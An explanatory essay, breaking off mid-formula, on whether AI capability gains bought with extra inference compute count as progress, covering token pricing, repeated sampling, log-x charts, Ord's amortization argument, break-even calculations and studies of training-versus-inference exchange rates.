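# Whether inference-time capability gains count as progress when each answer costs more compute

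## What does it mean to buy capability at inference?

A developer can get better answers out of an AI model either by training it further or by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. For most of the past decade, the large gains came from training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from making models bigger. A company pays for training once but pays for the extra computation with every question, and some writers conclude that gains from extra computation are therefore worth less.

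### Training and inference

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to the *Report*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) across billions or trillions of examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts problems, typically in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result, and the training procedure rewards correct answers by shifting the weights towards whatever produced them.

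Inference means running a trained model on a question, and the computation this takes is called inference compute or test-time compute. Inference scaling means raising capability by using more of it on each question. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares training to giving an employee more years to acquire skills, and inference scaling to giving the employee more time for each task. The comparison holds only partly, because employees learn on the job, while a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during inference. If a problem takes an hour of computation today, a similar one will take about an hour tomorrow.

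### What an answer costs

Models process text in units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 75 words of English. A model writes its output one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network, so a longer output takes more computation. Developers accordingly charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. The cost of an answer is roughly the number of output tokens times the output price per token, plus a usually smaller charge for the question.

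Customers pay for many tokens they never see. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem before answering, and this working is called a chain of thought. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says it can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and OpenAI bills all of them as output. In a sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden working.

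OpenAI's *Pricing* listed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. At those rates, a 500-token question costs half a cent and a 300-token answer costs one and a half cents, for a total of two cents. If the model writes 20,000 tokens of working before the same 300-token answer, the total is $1.02, so the customer pays 51 times as much for the same amount of text on the screen.

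Price per token alone is a poor guide to what an answer costs. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the dollar cost of every model call against the budget. GLM-5 cost $3.20 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20, but when each model answered 60 competition mathematics problems once, GLM-5 averaged 17.5 cents per problem and Opus averaged 10.3 cents. At those rates, GLM-5 must have written about ten times as many tokens per problem. Opus also got 95% of the problems right, compared with 65% for GLM-5.

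### Ways to spend more on one question

The simplest way to buy capability at inference is a longer chain of thought. Users had known since 2022 that telling a model to "think step by step" often improved its answers, and Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described OpenAI's o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. o1 added RL training, which made a long chain of thought productive by teaching the model to break a problem into steps, notice errors and try another approach. OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview in ChatGPT and to developers on 12 September 2024, describing the series as designed to "spend more time thinking before they respond". Paying ChatGPT users could send it 30 messages a week at launch. Developers can now adjust the amount of reasoning with a setting that, depending on the model, runs from "none" to "xhigh". In its guide, OpenAI advises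 them to use "xhigh" only where their tests show a clear benefit that justifies the added delay and cost.

A user can also run the model many times on the same question and keep one result. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this parallel scaling, and calls it sequential scaling when the model reworks a single attempt. If the answers are short enough to compare, the user can choose one by majority vote. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's research post on o1, gives results for the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for top American high-school math students. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 11.1 on average. A vote among 64 attempts raised that to 12.5, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 13.9. The first 64-fold increase in attempts therefore added 1.4 problems, and a further increase of about 16-fold,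 helped by a better method of choosing, added another 1.4. Google has since put parallel attempts into a consumer product. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a mode that generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before it answers.

Repeated attempts help far more when there is a reliable checker, because only one has to be correct. OpenAI tested a version of o1, trained further on programming, on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under contest rules, with 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The choice of which programs to submit also mattered. OpenAI estimates that choosing the 50 submissions at random from the candidates would have scored only 156.

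Extra compute can lower the score if it is spent badly. Yang and colleagues gave five inexpensive models 100 programming tasks. When each model wrote two programs and kept whichever passed more of the public example tests, 31 results improved compared with a single attempt and none got worse. When each model wrote three programs and judged them itself, which cost more for every model, 18 results improved and 61 got worse, an average loss of 8.6 percentage points. Much of this loss occurred because the judging step returned no usable choice in many cases. When the researchers replayed the same runs with a rule that kept the first available program in those cases, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points. Sequential methods can also lower scores. On tasks that involved operating everyday apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded 49% of the time unaided and 34% of the time when it stopped to review its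 own work every two steps, which raised the cost by half.

Those app tasks differ because the model acts as an agent. It issues a command, gets the result, and decides on the next command, perhaps hundreds of times, and each step adds tokens. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), in a passage that Willison quotes, reports that Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The multi-agent version also performed better, beating a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test.

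The gains from all of these methods tend to flatten out. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 independent agents on each of 12 long tasks and used an automatic scorer to pick the best result. Fifty agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. Letting each agent work longer helped even less on the task where they tried it, as doubling the session from 6 hours to 12 raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7.

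When the extra compute goes on repeated attempts, the gains flatten for a statistical reason. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* attempts is about μ + σ√(2 ln *N*) for large *N*, which grows very slowly. Exact values for the bell curve put the best of 10 attempts about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 10 attempts to 100 therefore takes 90 more attempts and adds about one standard deviation, while going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 more and adds about 0.7. Real scores are often far from a bell curve, and Wang and colleagues found that this simple model correctly predicted whether small teams of agents would beat lone agents for only 9 of their 12 tasks, so the formula is better for explaining why gains flatten than for forecasting results. In the formula, raising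 the mean raises the expected best score by the same amount for any number of attempts, and Wang and colleagues raised the mean by having agents share notes in teams of ten.

### How to read a log-x chart

Developers usually present results like these on a chart whose horizontal axis increases tenfold at each step (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Forethought's essay proposed the name "log-x chart", which is useful because such charts are easy to misread. Suppose a model scores 20% at a cost of one cent per question and 80% at a hundred times that cost. On a log-x chart, the points between these two fall on a straight line.

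| Spent per question | Score | Extra spending for the last 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 20% | |
| 10 cents | 50% | 9 cents |
| 1 dollar | 80% | 90 cents |

Each tenfold increase in cost adds 30 points, but going from 10 cents to a dollar costs ten times as much as going from one cent to 10. Each additional percentage point raises the cost by about 8%. On a chart with a linear cost axis, the straight line would become a curve that rises steeply, reaches half its total gain within the first tenth of the width, and then climbs slowly. Even on the original chart, the line can't stay straight forever, because no score can exceed 100%.

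The familiar Moore's law chart plots the number of transistors on a chip against the year. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential growth appears as a straight line and looks modest. When the logarithmic axis is instead the horizontal one, showing compute, a straight line looks like steady improvement even though each equal gain requires multiplying the compute.

OpenAI's o1 post included two such charts, one for RL training compute and one for inference compute, neither with numbers on the horizontal axis. RL training therefore has diminishing returns too. A straight line also doesn't show that a method is clever. Forethought's essay compares the o1 charts with results from Brown and colleagues' *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which simply ran language models repeatedly on the same problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Its lines were also roughly straight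 between scores of about 20% and 80%.

A change in the line itself can show improvement. A better model might reach every score at a tenth of the cost, which moves the whole line one step to the left. In the example above, it would score 50% for a cent and 80% for 10 cents. Its line might also be steeper or level off at a higher score, either of which would be a more substantial advance than a shift to the left, according to Forethought's essay. To see any of these changes, a reader needs results for the old and new models over the same range of spending.

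### Three meanings of progress

Suppose a company's new model scores 80% on a test where its old model scored 50%, but the new model uses ten times as much compute on each answer. If the old model would also have scored 80% with that much compute, has AI improved?

Whether these gains count as progress depends on what progress means. It could mean that some system can now do a task that none could do before, however much compute it uses. The olympiad program with 10,000 submissions per problem counts as progress in this sense, even though no contestant may submit that many. On the log-x chart, this kind of progress means following a line further to the right and finding that it keeps rising.

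Progress might instead mean that a task becomes cheap enough to be worth paying for. That depends on the buyer as much as the model. A law firm can easily pay a dollar per answer, but that price would ruin a free website with a million queries a day. Prices can also change for reasons that have little to do with AI research, such as cheaper chips or a thinner profit margin. OpenAI, for example, lists the current rate for one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as promotional.

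Or it might mean that getting the same score on a task takes less compute. On a chart with compute on a logarithmic x-axis, this shifts the curve to the left, which neither a price cut nor a bigger budget can do.

A model that scores higher only because it uses more compute per answer may make new tasks possible, but it does not reduce the compute needed to reach any given score. The tasks are also affordable only for buyers to whom the answer is worth the larger bill. In practice, gains seldom come from extra compute alone, because reasoning models changed two things at once. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two effects of RL training. It can make a model better at a fixed length of answer, and it also teaches the model to make good use of a much longer one. These effects have very different costs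 per use, and a score published without its cost combines them in a single number. Much of the later argument over whether AI progress stalled in 2025 depended on separating them.

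## Why does it matter that training is paid for once and answers are paid for each time?

A company that spends $100 million training a model spends the same amount whether the model answers a thousand questions or a hundred billion. It can therefore amortize that cost, or spread it over all the answers. It can't do the same with the cost of inference, which it pays again for each answer. Ord's argument that gains from inference scaling are worth less rests largely on this difference.

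### Ord's argument

In his October 2025 essay, Ord points out that major AI companies were already starting to use more compute to serve their models than to train them. If each answer then takes 10 or 100 times as much compute, the larger of the two expenses grows. He writes that serving costs, unlike training costs, "can't be made up in volume".

Ord explained in reply to readers that a company can usually recover a high fixed cost through volume, by keeping a product on sale for longer, finding more customers or persuading each customer to use it more. Inference costs rise in proportion to all of these, so the company can recover them only through the price. If it uses 100 times as much compute on each query, it needs customers who will pay roughly 100 times as much per query, and Ord doubts that it will find them. He guesses that companies will be able to increase inference tenfold only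 once cheaper chips and better algorithms have cut the cost of a token to a tenth. Earlier increases in training compute could pay for themselves in the market, but he expects further compute scaling to stop doing so soon for most users, and somewhat later for specialists.

The step from cost to price is the least certain part of the argument, because what customers will pay depends on what the extra compute gets them. One critic replied to Ord that people will pay more for a model that can complete much longer tasks, because those tasks are worth more. Someone who would pay 10 cents for a paragraph of advice might pay $100 for a finished piece of software. Both were guessing. Ord thought that another 100-fold increase in inference would not have much impact, but that a 1,000-fold or million-fold increase would. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost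 burden* (2026), agreed with Ord that serving more users does not amortize inference costs, but argued that the burden is temporary because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

Selling access to a language model has been much like selling software, with a large cost up front and a low cost for each additional customer (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). This rewards companies for setting low prices to gain customers, and tends to leave only a few in business. Ord argues that if the next hundredfold increase in compute went into answering questions instead of pretraining, smaller companies might be able to compete. A new model would also spread more slowly. After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run copies of it, but if each copy needs 100 times the compute, the chips can run only 1% as many. Stealing the weights would also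 be less valuable, because the thief would still have to buy the compute for every answer.

### The average cost of an answer

The argument fits in one line:

average cost per query = F/N + c

Here F is the cost of training, N is the number of queries the model answers over its lifetime, and c is the cost of running it on one query. As N grows, the training cost per query, F/N, shrinks towards zero, while c stays the same.

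Suppose a hypothetical model costs $100 million to train and 1 cent per query to run. The table shows its average cost per query at different volumes, and how that average changes if either cost rises tenfold.

| Lifetime queries | Original cost | Training costs 10 times more | Each answer costs 10 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11 cents | 101 cents | 20 cents |
| 10 billion | 2 cents | 11 cents | 11 cents |
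| 100 billion | 1.1 cents | 2 cents | 10.1 cents |

At 10 billion queries, the increase in training cost and the increase in running cost each add 9 cents per query. At 100 billion, the training increase adds only 0.9 cents per query, while the running increase still adds 9. At 1 billion, the training increase adds 90 cents per query, compared with 9 for the running increase.

The two increases are equal at 10 billion queries because at that volume the company has spent as much on answering (10 billion times 1 cent) as on training. In general, multiplying either cost by the same factor adds the same amount to the total cost when N = F/c, and above that volume, multiplying the running cost adds more. Companies had begun to use more compute on serving than on training, which matters to Ord's argument because it puts them past this crossover point.

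Running costs already take up much of what customers pay. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August 2025, had a gross margin of about 30%, which means compute took about 70 cents of every dollar of revenue. Software companies typically have margins of 60–80%. If every answer needed ten times the compute and prices stayed the same, OpenAI would spend about $7 on compute for each dollar of revenue, and each new customer would add to the loss.

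### Larger models cost more to run

So far the example has assumed that c stays the same when a company spends more on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a larger base model as improving all future queries at a large up-front cost. But a larger model also makes each of those queries more expensive.

The reason lies in how the computation works. A model's size is the number of its parameters, or individual weights. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, use a standard approximation in which training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text, and inference takes about 2 per parameter for every token processed. With P parameters and D tokens of training text:

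training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

compute per token at inference ≈ 2 × P

A developer with more training compute must decide how to divide it between more parameters (P) and more training data (D). According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers derived from more than 400 training runs, training is most efficient when both increase roughly in proportion. A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore means about ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Since inference compute depends on P, each token then takes about ten times as much compute to produce.

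A developer can avoid part of that increase. The Chinchilla law minimises training compute alone, whereas Sardana and colleagues minimised the total compute for training and inference, for a given model quality and amount of use. Their calculation is the formula above in units of compute. In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens for its users. Total compute is lowest with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. Training takes about 29% more compute, but each token at inference takes 55% less, and the total falls by 28%. The researchers conclude that developers expecting about a billion requests or more should train smaller models for longer than is optimal under the Chinchilla law.

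Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models and found that quality kept improving even with far more data per parameter than usual, but more slowly than predicted by a scaling law fitted only to runs with ordinary amounts of data. A developer who used a hundredfold increase in training compute entirely for more data would therefore keep the running cost the same but get a smaller improvement. The same increase would raise the running cost roughly tenfold for a developer who follows the Chinchilla law, and by less for one who plans for heavy use.

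GPT-4.5, for example, was a large model that was expensive to use. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (27 February 2025), presented it as the company's largest chat model and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. It answered without first writing a chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison compared this with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI chat model, and $15 and $60 for the reasoning model o1. GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output.

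At those rates, a 500-token question and a 300-token answer cost 8.25 cents with GPT-4.5 and less than half a cent with GPT-4o. With o1, they cost 2.55 cents plus the charge for hidden reasoning, and 950 tokens of reasoning brought the total to 8.25 cents. Customers who chose GPT-4.5, the larger model, paid that much for every query of that size, even when it needed no reasoning.

Price is only indirect evidence of running cost. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size, so nobody outside the company can check the price against the number of parameters. It also reported that OpenAI lacked the computing capacity to give all its paying users the model at once, and that shortage may have raised the price. But OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "very large and compute-intensive", and said this was why it cost more than GPT-4o and could not replace it. At launch, the company was unsure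 whether it would keep offering the model to developers.

What customers got for their money depended heavily on the task. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, up from 9.3% for GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3%. GPT-4.5 did best on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, with 62.5% correct, compared with 47% for o1, 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini. A model that never learned a fact can't usually recover it by thinking for longer, so for some purposes no amount of inference compute can replace a larger model. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reported that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, thought o1's lead over GPT-4.5 on most problems showed that pretraining was no longer the best place to spend compute.

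### When a larger model and longer thinking cost the same

With a running cost for the larger model, the formula can compare the two ways of buying the same improvement. Suppose that 100 times the training compute improves a model as much as 1,000 times the inference compute, which is roughly in line with published estimates. Suppose also that the larger model costs ten times as much to run. The average costs per query are:

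larger model: 100F/N + 10c

original model with longer thinking: F/N + 1,000c

The larger model and longer thinking cost the same per query when 99F/N = 990c, which gives N = F/(10c). For the invented model, with F at $100 million and c at 1 cent, they break even at 1 billion queries, at $10.10 per query. At 10 billion queries the larger model is cheaper, at $1.10 per query compared with $10.01 for longer thinking. At 100 million, longer thinking is cheaper, at $11 compared with $100.10.

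The larger model's higher running cost hardly affects this result. If the larger model cost no more to run than the original, the break-even point would be about 990 million queries instead of 1 billion, because 10 cents is small next to $10. On these assumptions, Ord's argument still holds after the correction, provided that every query needs the extra thinking.

Below the break-even number of queries, longer thinking costs less than more training, and for a handful of queries it costs far less. Ord warns that someone who wants a model's help with a few dangerous tasks, such as obtaining information about chemical or biological weapons, can afford a lot of compute for each one. He suggests that a model might match one trained with 1,000 times as much compute by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. Several regulations, including the EU AI Act, use training compute to decide which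 models need extra scrutiny, but a model below the threshold could perform like one above it if a user paid for enough inference.

The two routes also put different amounts of money at risk. In the example, the larger model costs $10 billion before it answers any queries. With longer thinking, the company spends the extra money only as queries arrive, so it spends little if few people use the product.

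### Paying for extra thinking only when it helps

Most queries don't need 1,000 times the compute. A user who wants a recipe converted to metric units gains nothing from an hour of reasoning. Ord himself notes that a user can use 1,000 times more compute on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple task, whereas a tenfold increase in pretraining raises the cost of everything the model does.

The comparison depends heavily on the share of queries hard enough to get the extra thinking. If only 1% get it, the average running cost of the original model is 0.99c + 0.01 × 1,000c, or 10.99c, slightly more than the larger model's 10c. The larger model then saves only about one cent per query, so recovering its extra training cost takes 1 trillion queries.

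| Share of queries that get 1,000 times the compute | Average running cost, original model | Break-even with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 | 1 billion queries |
| 10% | $1.01 | 11 billion |
| 2% | 21 cents | 90 billion |
| 1% | 11 cents | 1 trillion |
| 0.9% or less | under 10 cents | never |

Doubling the share from 1% to 2% lowers the break-even point by a factor of 11. Below about 0.9%, the larger model is more expensive at any volume, since it costs more both to train and to run. The break-even point also depends heavily on the larger model's running cost. If that were only 1 cent per query, the break-even point at a 1% share would be 99 billion queries instead of 1 trillion.

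A company can also use a large model selectively, keeping the small one for easy queries and sending only the hard 1% to the large one. It then pays to train both, but the average running cost is 1.09c, and the break-even point falls from 1 trillion queries to about 100 billion. OpenAI did something similar when it offered GPT-4.5 alongside GPT-4o rather than as a replacement.

Selective thinking also doesn't eliminate the per-query cost. If 1% of queries are hard, the average running cost in the example is still 11 times what it was, and the hard queries account for 91% of it. The company could perhaps charge users more for those queries, but that again depends on what people will pay. Ord observes that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference compute, and he concludes that users no longer all receive much the same service.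 Someone also has to decide which queries need the extra compute, and a wrong guess either wastes money or produces a worse answer.

OpenAI has since moved towards letting customers make that choice within a single model. It used to sell high-compute versions such as o1-pro and o3-pro as separate models. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models it is withdrawing, recommends replacing both with GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning mode set to "pro".

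### How long a model lasts

The formula also assumes that training happens once. AI companies replace their best models within months, which leaves little time to spread the cost of training each one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably did not recover the cost of developing GPT-5 in the four months before its successor arrived. Gross profit in those months was less than OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. If a company pays F again every few months, its training bill begins to look like a running cost.

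However, a company can keep earning money from a model after replacing it as the flagship. OpenAI plans to serve the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to developers until 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 until 23 October 2026. By contrast, it withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers on 14 July 2025, less than five months after launch. The period of availability overstates a model's useful life, because many customers move to the newer model as soon as it comes out. For GPT-5, a realistic period over which to spread the training cost is between 4 and 16 months.

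Losses during a model's lifetime may also result more from growth than from models' short lives. A contributor to *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a LessWrong discussion, gives the example of a company with a 50% gross margin. If its total compute stayed constant, it could use half to serve customers, and the revenue would pay for the other half, which it could use for research and for training next year's model. But if it needed three times as much compute next year, and wanted to spend as much on research now as it would then spend on serving, it would need 1.5 times its entire present supply for research alone. On this account, the gap between revenue and research spending comes from the rapid growth in compute and would close if the growth stopped.

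A model's short life matters more when fewer queries are hard. Suppose the invented model answers 5 billion queries a month. If all of them need the extra thinking, the larger model passes its break-even point of 1 billion queries in six days, so a four-month life is long enough. If 10% need it, breaking even takes a little over two months. At 2% it takes 18 months, longer than OpenAI will have served GPT-5, and at 1% it takes nearly 17 years. A company that could send only the hard 1% of queries to the larger model would still need about 20 months to break even.

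## How much extra inference does it take to match a better-trained model?

The break-even example assumed that 100 times the training compute is equivalent to 1,000 times the inference compute. Ord also uses the 1,000 figure and attributes it to two sources, a 2021 study of a board game and a 2023 Epoch AI report. The study implies a figure of about 225, and the report gives a range with 1,000 at its upper end.

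### From a board game to a rule of thumb

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program also searches possible continuations, and the size of this search can change without retraining. Jones trained the networks with searches of 64 positions, then tested them on a 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

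With ten times the training compute, a program needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

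Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, looked for the same kind of trade in language models, image models and games. They expected the following to be possible with models like GPT-4, then the newest:

| Kind of task | Saving in training compute | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or very specific skills | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
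| Tasks that need reasoning in steps, or that split into easier parts | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking, where many attempts are possible | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

Training and inference multiples apply to very different amounts of compute. In Villalobos and Atkinson's example of GPT-3, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and one pass through the network takes about 3 × 10¹¹. Multiplying the training compute by 10 adds about as much compute as multiplying the compute for 90 billion passes by 100.

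Ord's figure is therefore rough. Applying Jones's rate twice gives 15 × 15, or 225, less than a quarter of 1,000. Epoch's second row includes 1,000, but only as the least favourable rate for one class of tasks. Ord suggests elsewhere that 1,000 times the training might match 10,000 times the inference, which implies about 22 times the inference for each tenfold increase in training instead of 32. By contrast, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes the trade in the Epoch report as one-for-one, so that doubling one kind of compute makes up for halving the other. That is also at the edge of the range, since Villalobos and Atkinson say that a tenfold reduction on one side usually requires somewhat more than a tenfold increase on the other. In the break-even example, using 225 instead of 1,000 raises the number of queries the larger model needs to break even from 1 billion to 4.6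 billion.

Even within Hex, the rate at which search could replace training varied with playing strength, and the tradeoff disappeared at perfect play. When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's experiment, weak programs needed about 40 times the search to make up for a tenfold cut in training. Near perfect play, about 13 times the search made up for a 40-fold cut, because even a larger network could not reach perfect play without some search.

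A bigger problem is that the rule of thumb predates reasoning models and leaves out chain of thought, the technique they mainly rely on. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted curves for four other techniques, but not for chain of thought, because they found little data on how it scaled and most users at the time just turned it on or off.

### Many attempts and one right answer

The Epoch report's largest savings came from repeated attempts, which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues studied at much greater length in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B,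 a much smaller model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a stronger model solves a problem half the time. A weaker model with a 10% chance per attempt needs about 7 attempts to do as well. With a 1% chance it needs 69, and with a 0.01% chance it needs about 6,900. The number of attempts needed to match the stronger model can thus differ a thousandfold between problems on the same test.

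A model's average score doesn't show how much extra attempts will help, because that also depends on how its chance of success varies across problems. A model that averages 10% might have a 10% chance on every problem, in which case ten attempts at each would solve about 65% of them. It might instead have a 20% chance on half the problems and none on the rest. Ten attempts would then solve about 45%, and no number of attempts would solve more than 50%.

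In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually produce any answer, but this can take too long to be useful. Brown and colleagues gave eight models from the Pythia family, the largest with 12 billion parameters, 10,000 attempts at each programming problem, and none of them solved any. They suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code. But on competition mathematics, repeated sampling raised the share of problems solved by a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters from 0.27% to 57%.

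Where models did succeed, Brown and colleagues found that the coverage curves for different models in one family had about the same shape and slope when attempts were plotted on a log scale. The curves differed mainly in how far left or right they lay, so moving to a better model in the family was worth a roughly constant multiple of attempts. That multiple depended on the task. With equal inference compute, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on all three mathematics sets, but the larger model was almost always ahead on competitive programming.

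All these results depend on a reliable checker. Ordinary mathematics problems don't come with one, so Brown and colleagues tried majority votes and a reward model (a separate model that scores answers). Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model had produced the right answer to nearly every problem, but the selection method picked a wrong one more than half the time. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it can't find one that turns up once in a thousand attempts.

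Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the same limit in data from AlphaCode, a program-writing system. They estimated that with unlimited submissions, up to a million times the inference could replace about 1,000 times the training, though this required extrapolating over twice the range of their data. With ten submissions per problem, extra inference could replace at most 10 times the training, which took about 28 times the inference. Beyond that, generating more candidate programs didn't help because the filter could not reliably pick good ones.

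Automatic tests make mistakes too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results on the same program. For 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, published a month after Brown and colleagues' paper and a month before OpenAI released o1-preview. Using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 competition mathematics problems, they tested whether a fixed amount of compute was better spent on a model with about 14 times as many parameters or on more inference with the smaller model.

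The researchers first looked for the best way to use extra inference. They trained one version of the model to revise its own wrong answers and another to score each step of a solution. They then sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best method for each group. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on the easiest problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the performance of the usual approach, ranking many separate attempts, while using as little as a quarter of the compute.

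For the comparison, the larger model answered each question once. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same data, costs M times as much both to train and to run. A developer who keeps the small model can put all of that extra compute into inference, which multiplies the inference for each answer by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model generates for users divided by the number it was trained on. The factor of 3 appears because each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. With M at 14, the three cases that Snell and colleagues tested work out as follows:

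| Tokens generated per training token (R) | Inference budget of the small model, per answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

As in the break-even example, the more heavily a model is used, the less extra compute is available for each answer. The R = 22 case, where serving takes about seven times as much compute as training, is the closest of the three to a popular commercial product.

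With revisions, the small model still outperformed the larger one on easy questions at R = 22, so on those questions 16 times the inference helped at least as much as 14 times the training. On harder questions at the same R, the larger model did better. On the hardest fifth, no method of using the extra inference helped much, even with 256 answers per question, and more pretraining was the better use of compute. Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

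The design favoured the small model in several ways. The larger model got no extra inference and no additional training data, although the same compute would have been more effective if some of it had gone to training on more data. The researchers also didn't count the 2,048 attempts used to find out how hard each question was as part of the small model's compute. Because of these advantages, the small model's failure on the hardest fifth of questions is more telling than its wins on easy ones.

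The scorer was also a weak point here. On the easier problems, a more intensive search for highly scored solutions lowered accuracy as the compute budget grew. Some of the solutions it found were padded at the end with repetitive steps and apparently scored well despite being wrong.

### One formula for training and inference

The early studies took finished models and asked how much more inference could do for them. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, treated both kinds of compute as choices a developer makes together. Their scaling law extends the Chinchilla law with a term for repeated attempts:

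loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

P and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and k is the number of attempts per question. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to get at least one attempt right, so lower is better. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from data. Training compute limits P × D. Inference compute limits P × k, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts.

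Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, using eight simple tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. For a developer who plans to use many attempts, the best model under this law is much smaller than under the Chinchilla law and is trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. If the compute limit per token is one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model, for instance, a 700-million-parameter model can make 100 attempts. The researchers then trained new models of this kind, which beat the Chinchilla-style models at a range of inference budgets. Small models trained on more data were still the better choice after further training on example answers.

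Training a small model for so long wastes training compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that the waste grows quickly as parameters and data move away from their best balance, reaching orders of magnitude in extreme cases. In Roberts and colleagues' calculation, the extra attempts a smaller model can make on a fixed compute budget more than make up for this.

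The formula also gives an exchange rate. Let Δ be the amount by which the weaker model's two training terms exceed the stronger model's. To match a single attempt by the stronger model, the weaker one needs

k = (G / (G − Δ))^(1/γ)

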